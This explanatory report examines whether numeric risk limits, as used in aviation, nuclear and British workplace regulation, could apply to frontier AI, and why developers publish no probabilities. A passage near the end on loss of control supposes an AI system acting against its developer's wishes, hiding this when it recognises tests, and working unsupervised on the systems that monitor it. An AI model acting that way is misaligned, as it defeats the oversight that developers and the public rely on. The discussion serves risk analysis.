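One in a billion is not the overall chance of a crash, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors and excludes sabotage from its definition of external events. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable safety record. That record is good evidence for the whole system of rules, but the ban on catastrophic single failures may have contributed more to it than the numeric limit.

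### Britain's bands of tolerable risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 guide to how it makes decisions, sorts risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A chance below about 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A risk in between is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

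That last condition is the legal duty. Since a 1949 case about a mine collapse, British courts have held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In terms of Learned Hand's formula, the burden B would have to be much larger than P × L, not just larger. If workers face a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of death, the risk is inside the tolerable band, but their employer still breaks the law by refusing to install a cheap guard rail that would halve it. To show compliance, the employer has to justify its choice of precautions as well as any estimate of the remaining risk.

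HSE also proposed treating a disaster that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's severity threshold for frontier AI is nearly the same, but it has no accompanying frequency limit.

A country can make such a figure legally binding. Dutch law, for example, requires that the chance of an accident at a hazardous plant killing a person at a nearby home be no more than 1 in a million per year.

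### How engineers calculate such small probabilities

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. But a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies 3 million hours a year in total. A part that fails once per 100,000 hours will fail about 30 times a year (more if each aircraft has several), so engineers soon know its failure rate. They can then calculate the probability of a rare combination of failures that they may never observe.

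To do this they draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it. Where several independent failures must coincide, they multiply the probabilities. Where any one of several failures is enough, they add them, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. The FAA gives an example in which a hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present and the remaining failure happens once per million flight hours:

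1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

This calculation only works if the failures are independent. Suppose a component fails once per million hours, and 1% of those failures come from a power surge that also disables its backup. The surge would then cause a catastrophe once per 100 million hours, ten times the calculated rate. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled emergency generators at several reactors. Because failures can share a cause, the FAA treats a set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

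The calculation also depends on a stable design, because records from old parts are of little use for new ones that work differently. The calculation is even harder for software, because engineers may be unable to list all the states a complex system's software can be in, let alone test them. For software, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process for finding errors, and the process must be stricter when a failure would do more harm.

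### When the estimates were wrong

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Their answers ranged from working engineers' estimates of about 1 in 100 per flight to managers' estimates of about 1 in 100,000.

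Feynman could check the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 because they had stated it. It implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. He compared this with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in almost 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible with mature designs and special care.

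The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and about 39% by the engineers'.

NASA's managers apparently underestimated the risk because they turned a goal into an estimate. Officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. No regulator had set a maximum probability of failure for the shuttle, so the case shows that institutions can produce optimistic figures even without a limit.

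The FAA's limit on the probability of a failure depends on how severe the failure would be. A "major" failure may happen about once per 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and unlike a catastrophic one it may result from a single fault. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing rated its unintended activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The software was therefore allowed to rely on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

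Boeing may have believed its assumption about pilots, but a manufacturer under a limit like the FAA's benefits from a milder severity rating, which rests on judgment rather than failure data. To comply with a law on aircraft certification that Congress passed in 2020, the FAA asked manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compared risk assessments for nuclear reactors with operating experience. Reactors designed by General Electric have a backup system for shutting down if the control rods fail. The assessments rated this system as highly reliable, but it was much less reliable in practice. If engineers assume that a backup fails once in 10,000 attempts and it really fails once in 100, every accident sequence that involves that failure is 100 times as likely as they think.

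The group also compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but later calculated that it was only twice as likely. The ratios do not show whether the recalculation corrected a mistake or used more favourable assumptions, but they do show that an estimate can change several-fold when analysts revise their work. Outsiders could not have made this comparison if both plants had only been rated "low".

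Experience is a weaker check on the core damage benchmark. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, with major core damage accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one would expect about 1.5 accidents over that period, with an 18% chance of three or more. Counting Fukushima's three damaged reactors separately raises the total to five, but they shared a cause. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the true frequency was above the benchmark. It also combines American plants with plants of very different designs elsewhere.

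### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

AI developers have few of these advantages. A neural network has no separate parts, like pumps or valves, with their own failure rates, and developers often replace a model within months, before they have much experience with it. Copies of the same model share its flaws, so having one copy check another is not independent protection. Many of the feared catastrophes would also start with a deliberate attack, which the nuclear and aviation figures leave out.

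AI developers can test the same model thousands of times to measure how often a particular safeguard fails, and researchers have begun to build risk models from such data. The closest precedent for using rough estimates is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals. The commission published numeric goals in 1986, even though most of the accidents they covered had never happened, and used them to judge its regulations rather than to license individual plants.

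## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to set a limit?

Specialists have produced rough estimates for biological and cyber risks, but their answers to the same question can differ by a factor of ten or even 200. These estimates could support some limits but not others, and a limit is much easier to apply if it lies outside the range of the specialists' answers. For loss of control, assessors have no past events to start from, and their estimates depend almost entirely on their assumptions.

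### The case that nobody can estimate it

In its brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons why limits on risk are hard to set for frontier AI: a lack of historical data, the possibility of new kinds of failure, and the difficulty of modelling how AI and society affect each other. Koessler and colleagues agree that unreliable estimates are the main obstacle. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

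No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no frequency to measure. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show whether the yearly probability was 1% or 0.01%, even though these differ by a factor of 100. The probability of such a decade would be about 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

Attackers also change their methods. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give the example of Clop, a ransomware group that used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. An estimate based on the cost of recovering encrypted files would have gone out of date. The record of past attacks is also incomplete, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

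AI models change even faster. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked biologists and forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

A high test score may not lead to real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the link between test performance and risk as an open question. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues know of no objective data that connect a benchmark score to a change in real-world risk, so experts have to judge the connection themselves.

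Finally, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a new drug. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so they mainly have to find out how often the drug causes it. But frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined, and an analyst can't assign probabilities to those.

Because analysts may overlook some of the ways a model could cause harm, it is harder to show that a risk is acceptable than to show that it is not. Adding an overlooked scenario can raise the total risk but never lower it. If the limit is a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the listed scenarios correctly add up to 2%, the risk is over the limit whatever is missing, but if they add up to 0.5%, the missing scenarios could still put it over.

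### Limits that inform a decision without making it

Koessler and colleagues accept most of these difficulties and still want developers to define limits on risk. A limit concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may apply to an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company that measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit can also spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, although it needs only estimates for that, not a limit. A limit gives the company a reason to act on its estimates. It also lets the company choose how to meet it, so regulators don't have to lock in today's safeguards while the technology is still changing.

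However, they expect limits to give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They also take seriously the objection that AI, like electricity, has countless uses, so regulators would have to decide which consequences count.

Somebody must also choose the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators in various industries and countries. The yearly chance that these regulators considered acceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. These limits differ by a factor of up to 100,000, so people may disagree even more about the right limit than about the size of the risk.

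Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise. A developer would use a limit on risk to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. It could also compare its risk estimates directly with the limit, but only as one consideration among several. Exceeding the limit might oblige the developer to notify its board or run further tests. A number used this way is not strictly a numeric limit. Koessler and colleagues would give it more weight if risk estimates became more reliable.

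One weakness of the compromise is that placing a capability threshold correctly requires much the same estimate as judging a release. An estimate too poor for judging releases may also be too poor for setting thresholds. One possible answer is that a company can set its thresholds before it has to decide about any particular model, and correct them later. Koessler and colleagues also want companies to draw on expert judgment and general principles of safe design, such as having more than one layer of protection, when setting thresholds.

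### How a quantitative model works

A quantitative model breaks one hard question into several smaller ones. Suppose that 100 groups in the world might want to carry out a certain biological attack. Each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and 2% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is

100 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year,

or one every 50 years. If an AI model doubles the success rate to 4%, the number rises to 0.04. The model has added 0.02 attacks a year. If each attack kills 1,000 people, that is 20 expected deaths a year.

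The 1% is probably the weakest of these figures, because groups that plan such attacks hide their intentions. The table shows what happens if the true figure is ten times lower or higher.

| Yearly chance that a group tries | Attacks a year without AI | Attacks a year added by AI | Expected deaths a year added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 |

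Whether this range is too wide depends on the limit. The model is acceptable in all three rows if a company may add at most 500 expected deaths a year, and unacceptable in all three if it may add at most one. The answer depends on the row only if the limit falls inside the range, such as 50.

The uncertainty also changes the expected loss. If the three rows are equally likely, the average is (2 + 20 + 200) ÷ 3 = 74 deaths a year, which puts the model over a limit of 50 even though the middle estimate is 20. An assessor who uses a single best guess for each input can badly understate the expected loss.

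Each additional uncertain input widens the range. If the attempt rate, the success rate and the death toll could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. But the three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is about a factor of 54 either way (10 to the power of √3). Analysts usually calculate such ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times.

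AI may also affect more than one input. If the model doubled both the chance that a group tries and its chance of success, there would be 0.08 attacks a year, and the added deaths would rise from 20 to 60.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates developers' frameworks, have built models of this kind for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The cyber report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues applies it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by elite hacking organisations.

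Each model starts from a world with little or no AI and takes four kinds of input: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. To estimate the likelihood of success, the researchers divide an attempt into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They then estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, and multiply these chances together.

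They then estimate how these inputs would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one benchmark to one input. The newer models give an expected yearly loss in dollars for each level of AI ability. If these estimates were reliable, a developer could use them to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold.

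To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For each set, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

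This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts and had one human specialist look for implausible results.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce the loss. Claude explained that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, but part of the reduction seems to be an artefact of how the estimates were made. The baseline estimates had long tails of very high values, and Claude often gave narrower ranges, which cut off those tails and lowered the average.

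Both the human experts and Claude estimated how AI affects ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together could make the experts' figure for the increase in total risk more than ten times Claude's.

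The human estimates also had problems. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The combined estimates were so skewed that their average lay above the middle half of the range. A few high values similarly pull up the average in the biological example.

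Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their models. The models leave out improvements in defence and the safeguards on AI systems, both of which would reduce the risk. They may also understate rare, extremely costly attacks. Many of the results are multiples of a baseline, and a multiple alone is not enough to set a limit. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the same percentage rise causes far more deaths when the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks.

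Still, the exercise shows reviewers where the uncertainty comes from, which a rating of "moderate" would not. Claude and the human experts roughly agreed on how likely each step of an attack was to succeed, but not on how many attackers there would be or how much damage they would do. Better data on those two quantities would probably improve the estimate more than another hacking benchmark would.

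### What forecasters expect in biology

The most direct estimates of the probability of a catastrophe come from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. For the 2025 study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, it surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

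*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey, from 2026. It included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). They answered a similar question before and after learning the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than novices with only the internet. The table gives the median answers from both surveys, and the 2025 figures include only the specialists' answers.

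| Survey | Assumption | Chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 0.3% |
| 2025 | AI matches top virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| 2025 | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 | The same, but with safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |
| 2026 | None, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
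| 2026 | None, after the trial's results | 0.2% |
| 2026 | A new trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| 2026 | A new trial in which 50% of novices succeed | 1.3% |

A regulator could apply a limit to figures like these, such as allowing AI to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an outbreak. By the 2025 medians, AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would add 0.95 points without protections, which is over the limit, but only 0.1 points with them. These figures describe AI as a whole, so a limit for one developer would require an estimate of that developer's share of the added risk. The baseline also includes laboratory accidents and attackers who never use AI.

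The forecasters disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In the first round of the 2026 survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, the middle half still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

The forecasters also made large errors on questions that researchers could check. In 2026, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the trial's core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The median forecast was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters. In the 2025 survey, most participants expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on the troubleshooting test. Forecasters therefore underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated its help in a laboratory, so no simple correction would fix both errors.

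The 1.5% figure is especially hard to interpret because AI met its condition so early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the 2025 study, the specialists were estimating the risk if AI reached that level by early 2026. AI had reached it by April 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%, because people who thought this ability was years away may have pictured a model that was also more capable in other ways. In the second survey, the median was still 0.3% before participants saw the trial's results.

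Of the 65 people who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The range of answers narrowed considerably, which suggests more experiments could make estimates more useful. But the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about the risk.

### The argument from terrorism insurance

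Insurers have dealt with a similar shortage of data on terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) recommends that the US government create an AI version of a programme it set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. The programme costs the government $4–7 million a year to run.

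In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Recamara (2026) reports in *TRIA has never paid a claim* that the Treasury put the insured losses from such an attack at $14.6 billion.

Insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, but the Treasury does not ask them how likely the attack is. For AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the loss.

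The loss estimates could still be useful. If a cyberattack shuts down hospitals for a week, the damage is much the same whether or not the attackers used AI, so insurers can estimate it from what they know about other disasters. But Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global, with one disaster setting off others, and that nobody knows how well the method would scale.

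*Dark Speculation* goes further, proposing that one team invent detailed catastrophes and that underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, give each one a probability as well as a loss. The two groups would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly to imagine more of the possible disasters. This would improve on an estimate based only on past AI catastrophes, which would be zero because there have been none.

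But underwriters would have much less information than usual when they chose the probabilities. Scenarios also become less likely as they become more detailed. The Treasury has used the scenario of a radioactive bomb at one street corner in Atlanta, which is far less likely than a radioactive bomb somewhere in an American city. To compare such scenarios with a limit, somebody would have to decide how many similar events each one represents, without counting any of them twice. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can make reasoning about the deep uncertainty around AI more systematic but cannot remove that uncertainty.

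### Does a capability threshold already contain an estimate?

SaferAI argues in a blog post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, that any company that chooses a capability threshold is already choosing a numeric risk tolerance, whether it realises this or not. This is its reply to developers who say that risk is too uncertain to quantify. In the post's imaginary conversation, one person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a certain attack could kill more than a million people, while another puts the chance of that at about 5% and considers it acceptable. They disagree about the probability of harm and how much risk to tolerate, which no test of the model's abilities could settle.

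This is right about the consequences of a threshold. In the biological example, suppose a company allows its model to at most double attackers' success rate. It then accepts 20 added deaths a year if 1% of groups try, and 200 if 10% do. The company faces this uncertainty even if it never writes down an attempt rate.

The reply is less convincing as a description of what developers think. A developer that considers the risk tiny but would tolerate very little could set the same threshold as one that considers it substantial but would tolerate a lot. Another might choose a threshold because its tests give clear results at that level, without estimating the risk. An outsider therefore can't infer a probability from the threshold alone. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about how much uplift counts as "significant", which makes their thresholds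 hard to compare.

The reply also doesn't make the estimates any better. Capability thresholds are easier to enforce because two assessors can usually agree on whether a model passed a test, even if neither knows how many deaths that implies. But a company may then consistently enforce a threshold set at the wrong level of risk. Publishing even a wide range for the risk at the threshold would expose that problem without requiring the company to base its decision on a single number.

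### Where a limit could work now

Cybercrime is the most promising case because it happens constantly. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and real losses barely change, analysts can quickly see that something is wrong. After they have corrected the model a few times, a limit on yearly losses from AI-assisted ransomware might be workable. Those corrections would be much less useful for estimating the likelihood of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people, because such an attack would have different targets and probably different motives from ordinary crime. That estimate would remain nearly as uncertain as those in biology.

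Large biological attacks are rare, but history still gives a rough upper bound on their likelihood. If a certain kind of attack had a yearly chance above about 6%, the chance of going fifty years without one would be under 5%. This bound comes from a world without today's AI, but researchers can use laboratory trials to measure how much AI changes individual steps in carrying out an attack.

Whether the probability can be estimated well enough depends partly on the limit. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, so a limit of 5% on the total risk would be easy to apply but would rule out very little. A limit of 0.1% would be stricter, but it lies inside that range, so forecasters would disagree about whether a model met it. A developer could decide in advance how to handle such disagreement, for example by holding back a model unless at least three-quarters of a panel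 put the risk below the limit. The panel could still be wrong, but the developer could not pick the most convenient forecaster afterwards.

None of this is easy to apply to loss of control. SaferAI's approach estimates how AI changes a baseline, but for a kind of event that has never happened, the baseline may be zero, and multiplying it would still give zero. Murray and colleagues run into this problem even with amateur hackers who attack a uranium plant. An assessor would also have to estimate from scratch how likely an AI system is to try to act against its developer's wishes, and tests may not reveal this if the system can recognise them. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control eventually, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks.

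An assessor can always give a probability for loss of control. But if one set of assumptions gives a yearly chance of 1 in a million, another gives 10%, and there is no evidence from events or experiments to favour either, then whether a system meets a 1% limit depends on who assesses it, and the dispute becomes one about whom to choose.

A limit on total risk would have the same problem. Suppose the estimates run from 0.1% to 0.3% for cyberattacks, from 0.01% to 1% for biological attacks, and from 0.0001% to 10% for loss of control. The total then runs from about 0.1% to about 11%, and nearly all of that range is due to loss of control. With separate limits, the better estimates would still be usable. American regulators once set separate limits for rocket launches, at 30 in a million for each of three hazards, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer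 could set numeric limits for cyber and biological risks and use a different kind of rule for loss of control, such as not letting a model work unsupervised on the systems that monitor it.

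## Are developers avoiding a number they could give?

Developers are probably avoiding a number they could give, at least in part. Specialists have produced rough estimates for biological and cyber risks, so technical difficulty alone doesn't explain why no developer has published even a wide range or a provisional limit for them. Developers also have several reasons to prefer words to numbers. But no public document appears to show a company withholding a number for one of those reasons. Evaluators and governments, which don't sell AI models, also mostly use words.

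### The accusation and the replies

The accusation is that a developer could state a rough limit or range but declines to because doing so would be against its interests. This does not apply to a company that cannot produce a meaningful number, or to one that could but has never thought one useful.

The fullest version of this criticism is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published in April 2025 in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who write for themselves and not for the institute, reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had at the time. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for producing probabilities. They write that the companies communicate "in ways that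 hide the hard problems".

Collman and colleagues give highly persuasive models as one example. Anthropic left these out of its commitments because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough, although the same policy called for a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood risk is not necessarily small, and that to leave persuasion out, Anthropic would have to argue that the chance of it causing a catastrophe is below some figure.

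Collman and colleagues blame incentives for the missing numbers. They expect that an honest estimate of the total risk would look reckless, scare off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. They therefore think the omission is no coincidence, though they admit they can "only guess" at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism behind it.

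The argument that developers are avoiding a number they could give relies on its proponents' belief that the risk is very high. A company that thought its risk was tiny would have a reason to publish its estimate, so silence might suggest that the estimate is uncomfortably high. But a company gains little from publishing a reassuring figure that nobody can check, so it might keep quiet even if its estimate was low.

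Their request is fairly modest. The framework need not contain figures, and companies could show their estimates to auditors and regulators in closed sessions. Even a guess to the nearest factor of ten would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* makes a milder suggestion, that some developers may already make such estimates privately but not publish them "because numbers seem unserious". Later documents partly support this. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm, and Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages, but neither has published the results. The two companies can therefore hardly claim that no estimate is possible, though they can still claim that their estimates are too poor to publish or to be bound by.

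None of the five companies appears to have answered the MIRI critique directly. The industry's general reply, made through the Frontier Model Forum, is that the risk is too hard to estimate. Anthropic has also written that its staff could not agree on a likelihood for one of its four risks.

### Would a number make lawsuits worse?

A written risk analysis can expose a company to large jury awards. In the 1970s and 1980s, American carmakers compared the cost of safety improvements with the value of the lives they would save, and lawyers later showed these calculations to juries. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. An internal memo had valued the deaths from fuel fires at $2.40 per existing car, and the plaintiffs said a safer fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror said, "We're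 just like numbers, I feel, to them." A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes two experiments on this reaction. In the first, 489 jury-eligible people read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system, which would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Each group read a different account of how the company had made its decision. The last two rows of the table come from the second experiment, which had 206 participants.

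| What the company had done | Share who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as the courts did | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the car safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

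The company that used the regulator's figure did worst. At $3 million per life, ten lives are worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost, so the company had correctly applied the government's method. Viscusi suspects that jurors took the company's figure as an amount their penalty had to exceed.

The experiments may exaggerate what happens in court. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a comment on the first experiment, MacCoun notes that simulations can demonstrate a bias but not measure its size in real trials. Participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. MacCoun adds that jurors may object to trading lives for money at all, which would be a disagreement about values rather than a mistake. If so, a company that published a maximum probability without putting a price on a life might provoke less anger, though neither experiment tested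 this.

Skipping the analysis did little to protect the carmaker anyway, since 85% of participants wanted to punish it for doing so. AI developers would be in an even weaker position because, after years of public warnings, they could not claim that they had never considered the possibility of a catastrophe.

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups cite the companies' own statements that AI could someday destroy humanity. The groups claim that the companies are "knowingly" building catastrophically risky technology, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). A published estimate of 2% would be stronger evidence of knowledge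 than the phrase "not negligible", but the suit shows that warnings without numbers also create legal risk.

The juror experiments may not apply to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), because the plaintiffs seek a court order and California judges generally decide such claims without a jury. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk. The jurors' errors were especially large for unlikely disasters with huge losses, a category that would include an AI catastrophe.

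Viscusi believes that carmakers stopped analysing risk because of verdicts like the one against General Motors. His evidence is mostly that he found no recent analyses, and that the company's 315-page report on a faulty ignition switch, linked to at least 13 deaths, mentions none. Critics draw the same kind of inference from AI developers' missing numbers. Both inferences have the same weakness, which is that the analyses or numbers could be missing for other reasons. There is somewhat better evidence that AI developers worry about written analyses. When the EU was drafting its Code of Practice, some respondents warned that a disclosure rule could lead legal departments to restrict internal research on systemic risk.

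Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour under which a company could cite a sound risk analysis in its own defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it. Lawmakers could offer AI developers similar protection. If developers still published no numbers, fear of lawsuits would probably not be the reason.

### Warnings to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also admits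 that its models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). None of the three articles quotes a probability of catastrophe from the filing.

American securities law makes it safest for a company to warn of risks at length and in words, without giving probabilities. A company must disclose its material risks but doesn't have to say how likely they are, and investors who lose money can sue over a warning it left out. Giving a probability would expose the company to more lawsuits, because investors could also sue if its staff had privately thought the risk was higher.

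The prospectus is therefore consistent with a company avoiding numbers, but not with Anthropic hiding the danger from investors. The share offering also cannot be the original reason Anthropic's framework lacks a numeric limit, because the framework has lacked one since 2023.

### Public reaction, discretion and competition

Embarrassment is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an official figure, because senior people at Anthropic continue to give personal figures in public. These figures do attract attention. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) describes that week as the one in which such fears went mainstream. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential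 risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) identifies the colleague as Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, and gives the period as the next decade. A company could expect at least as much attention for an official figure.

The evidence is stronger that developers want to keep discretion. Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels" in a policy whose basic principle, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is flexibility. Its plans now depend on making a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz thinks the old thresholds were meant to bind the company, or at least make it admit when it broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a related aim was to create "forcing functions" that would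 push companies to reduce risks urgently.

A numeric limit would constrain a company more than a verbal one. Developers have also dropped numbers that they could measure. For example, xAI replaced two test cutoffs with "an overall judgment". It could easily have run the tests again, so infeasibility was not the reason, but xAI may have had a good reason to drop the cutoffs because they were poor measures of catastrophic risk.

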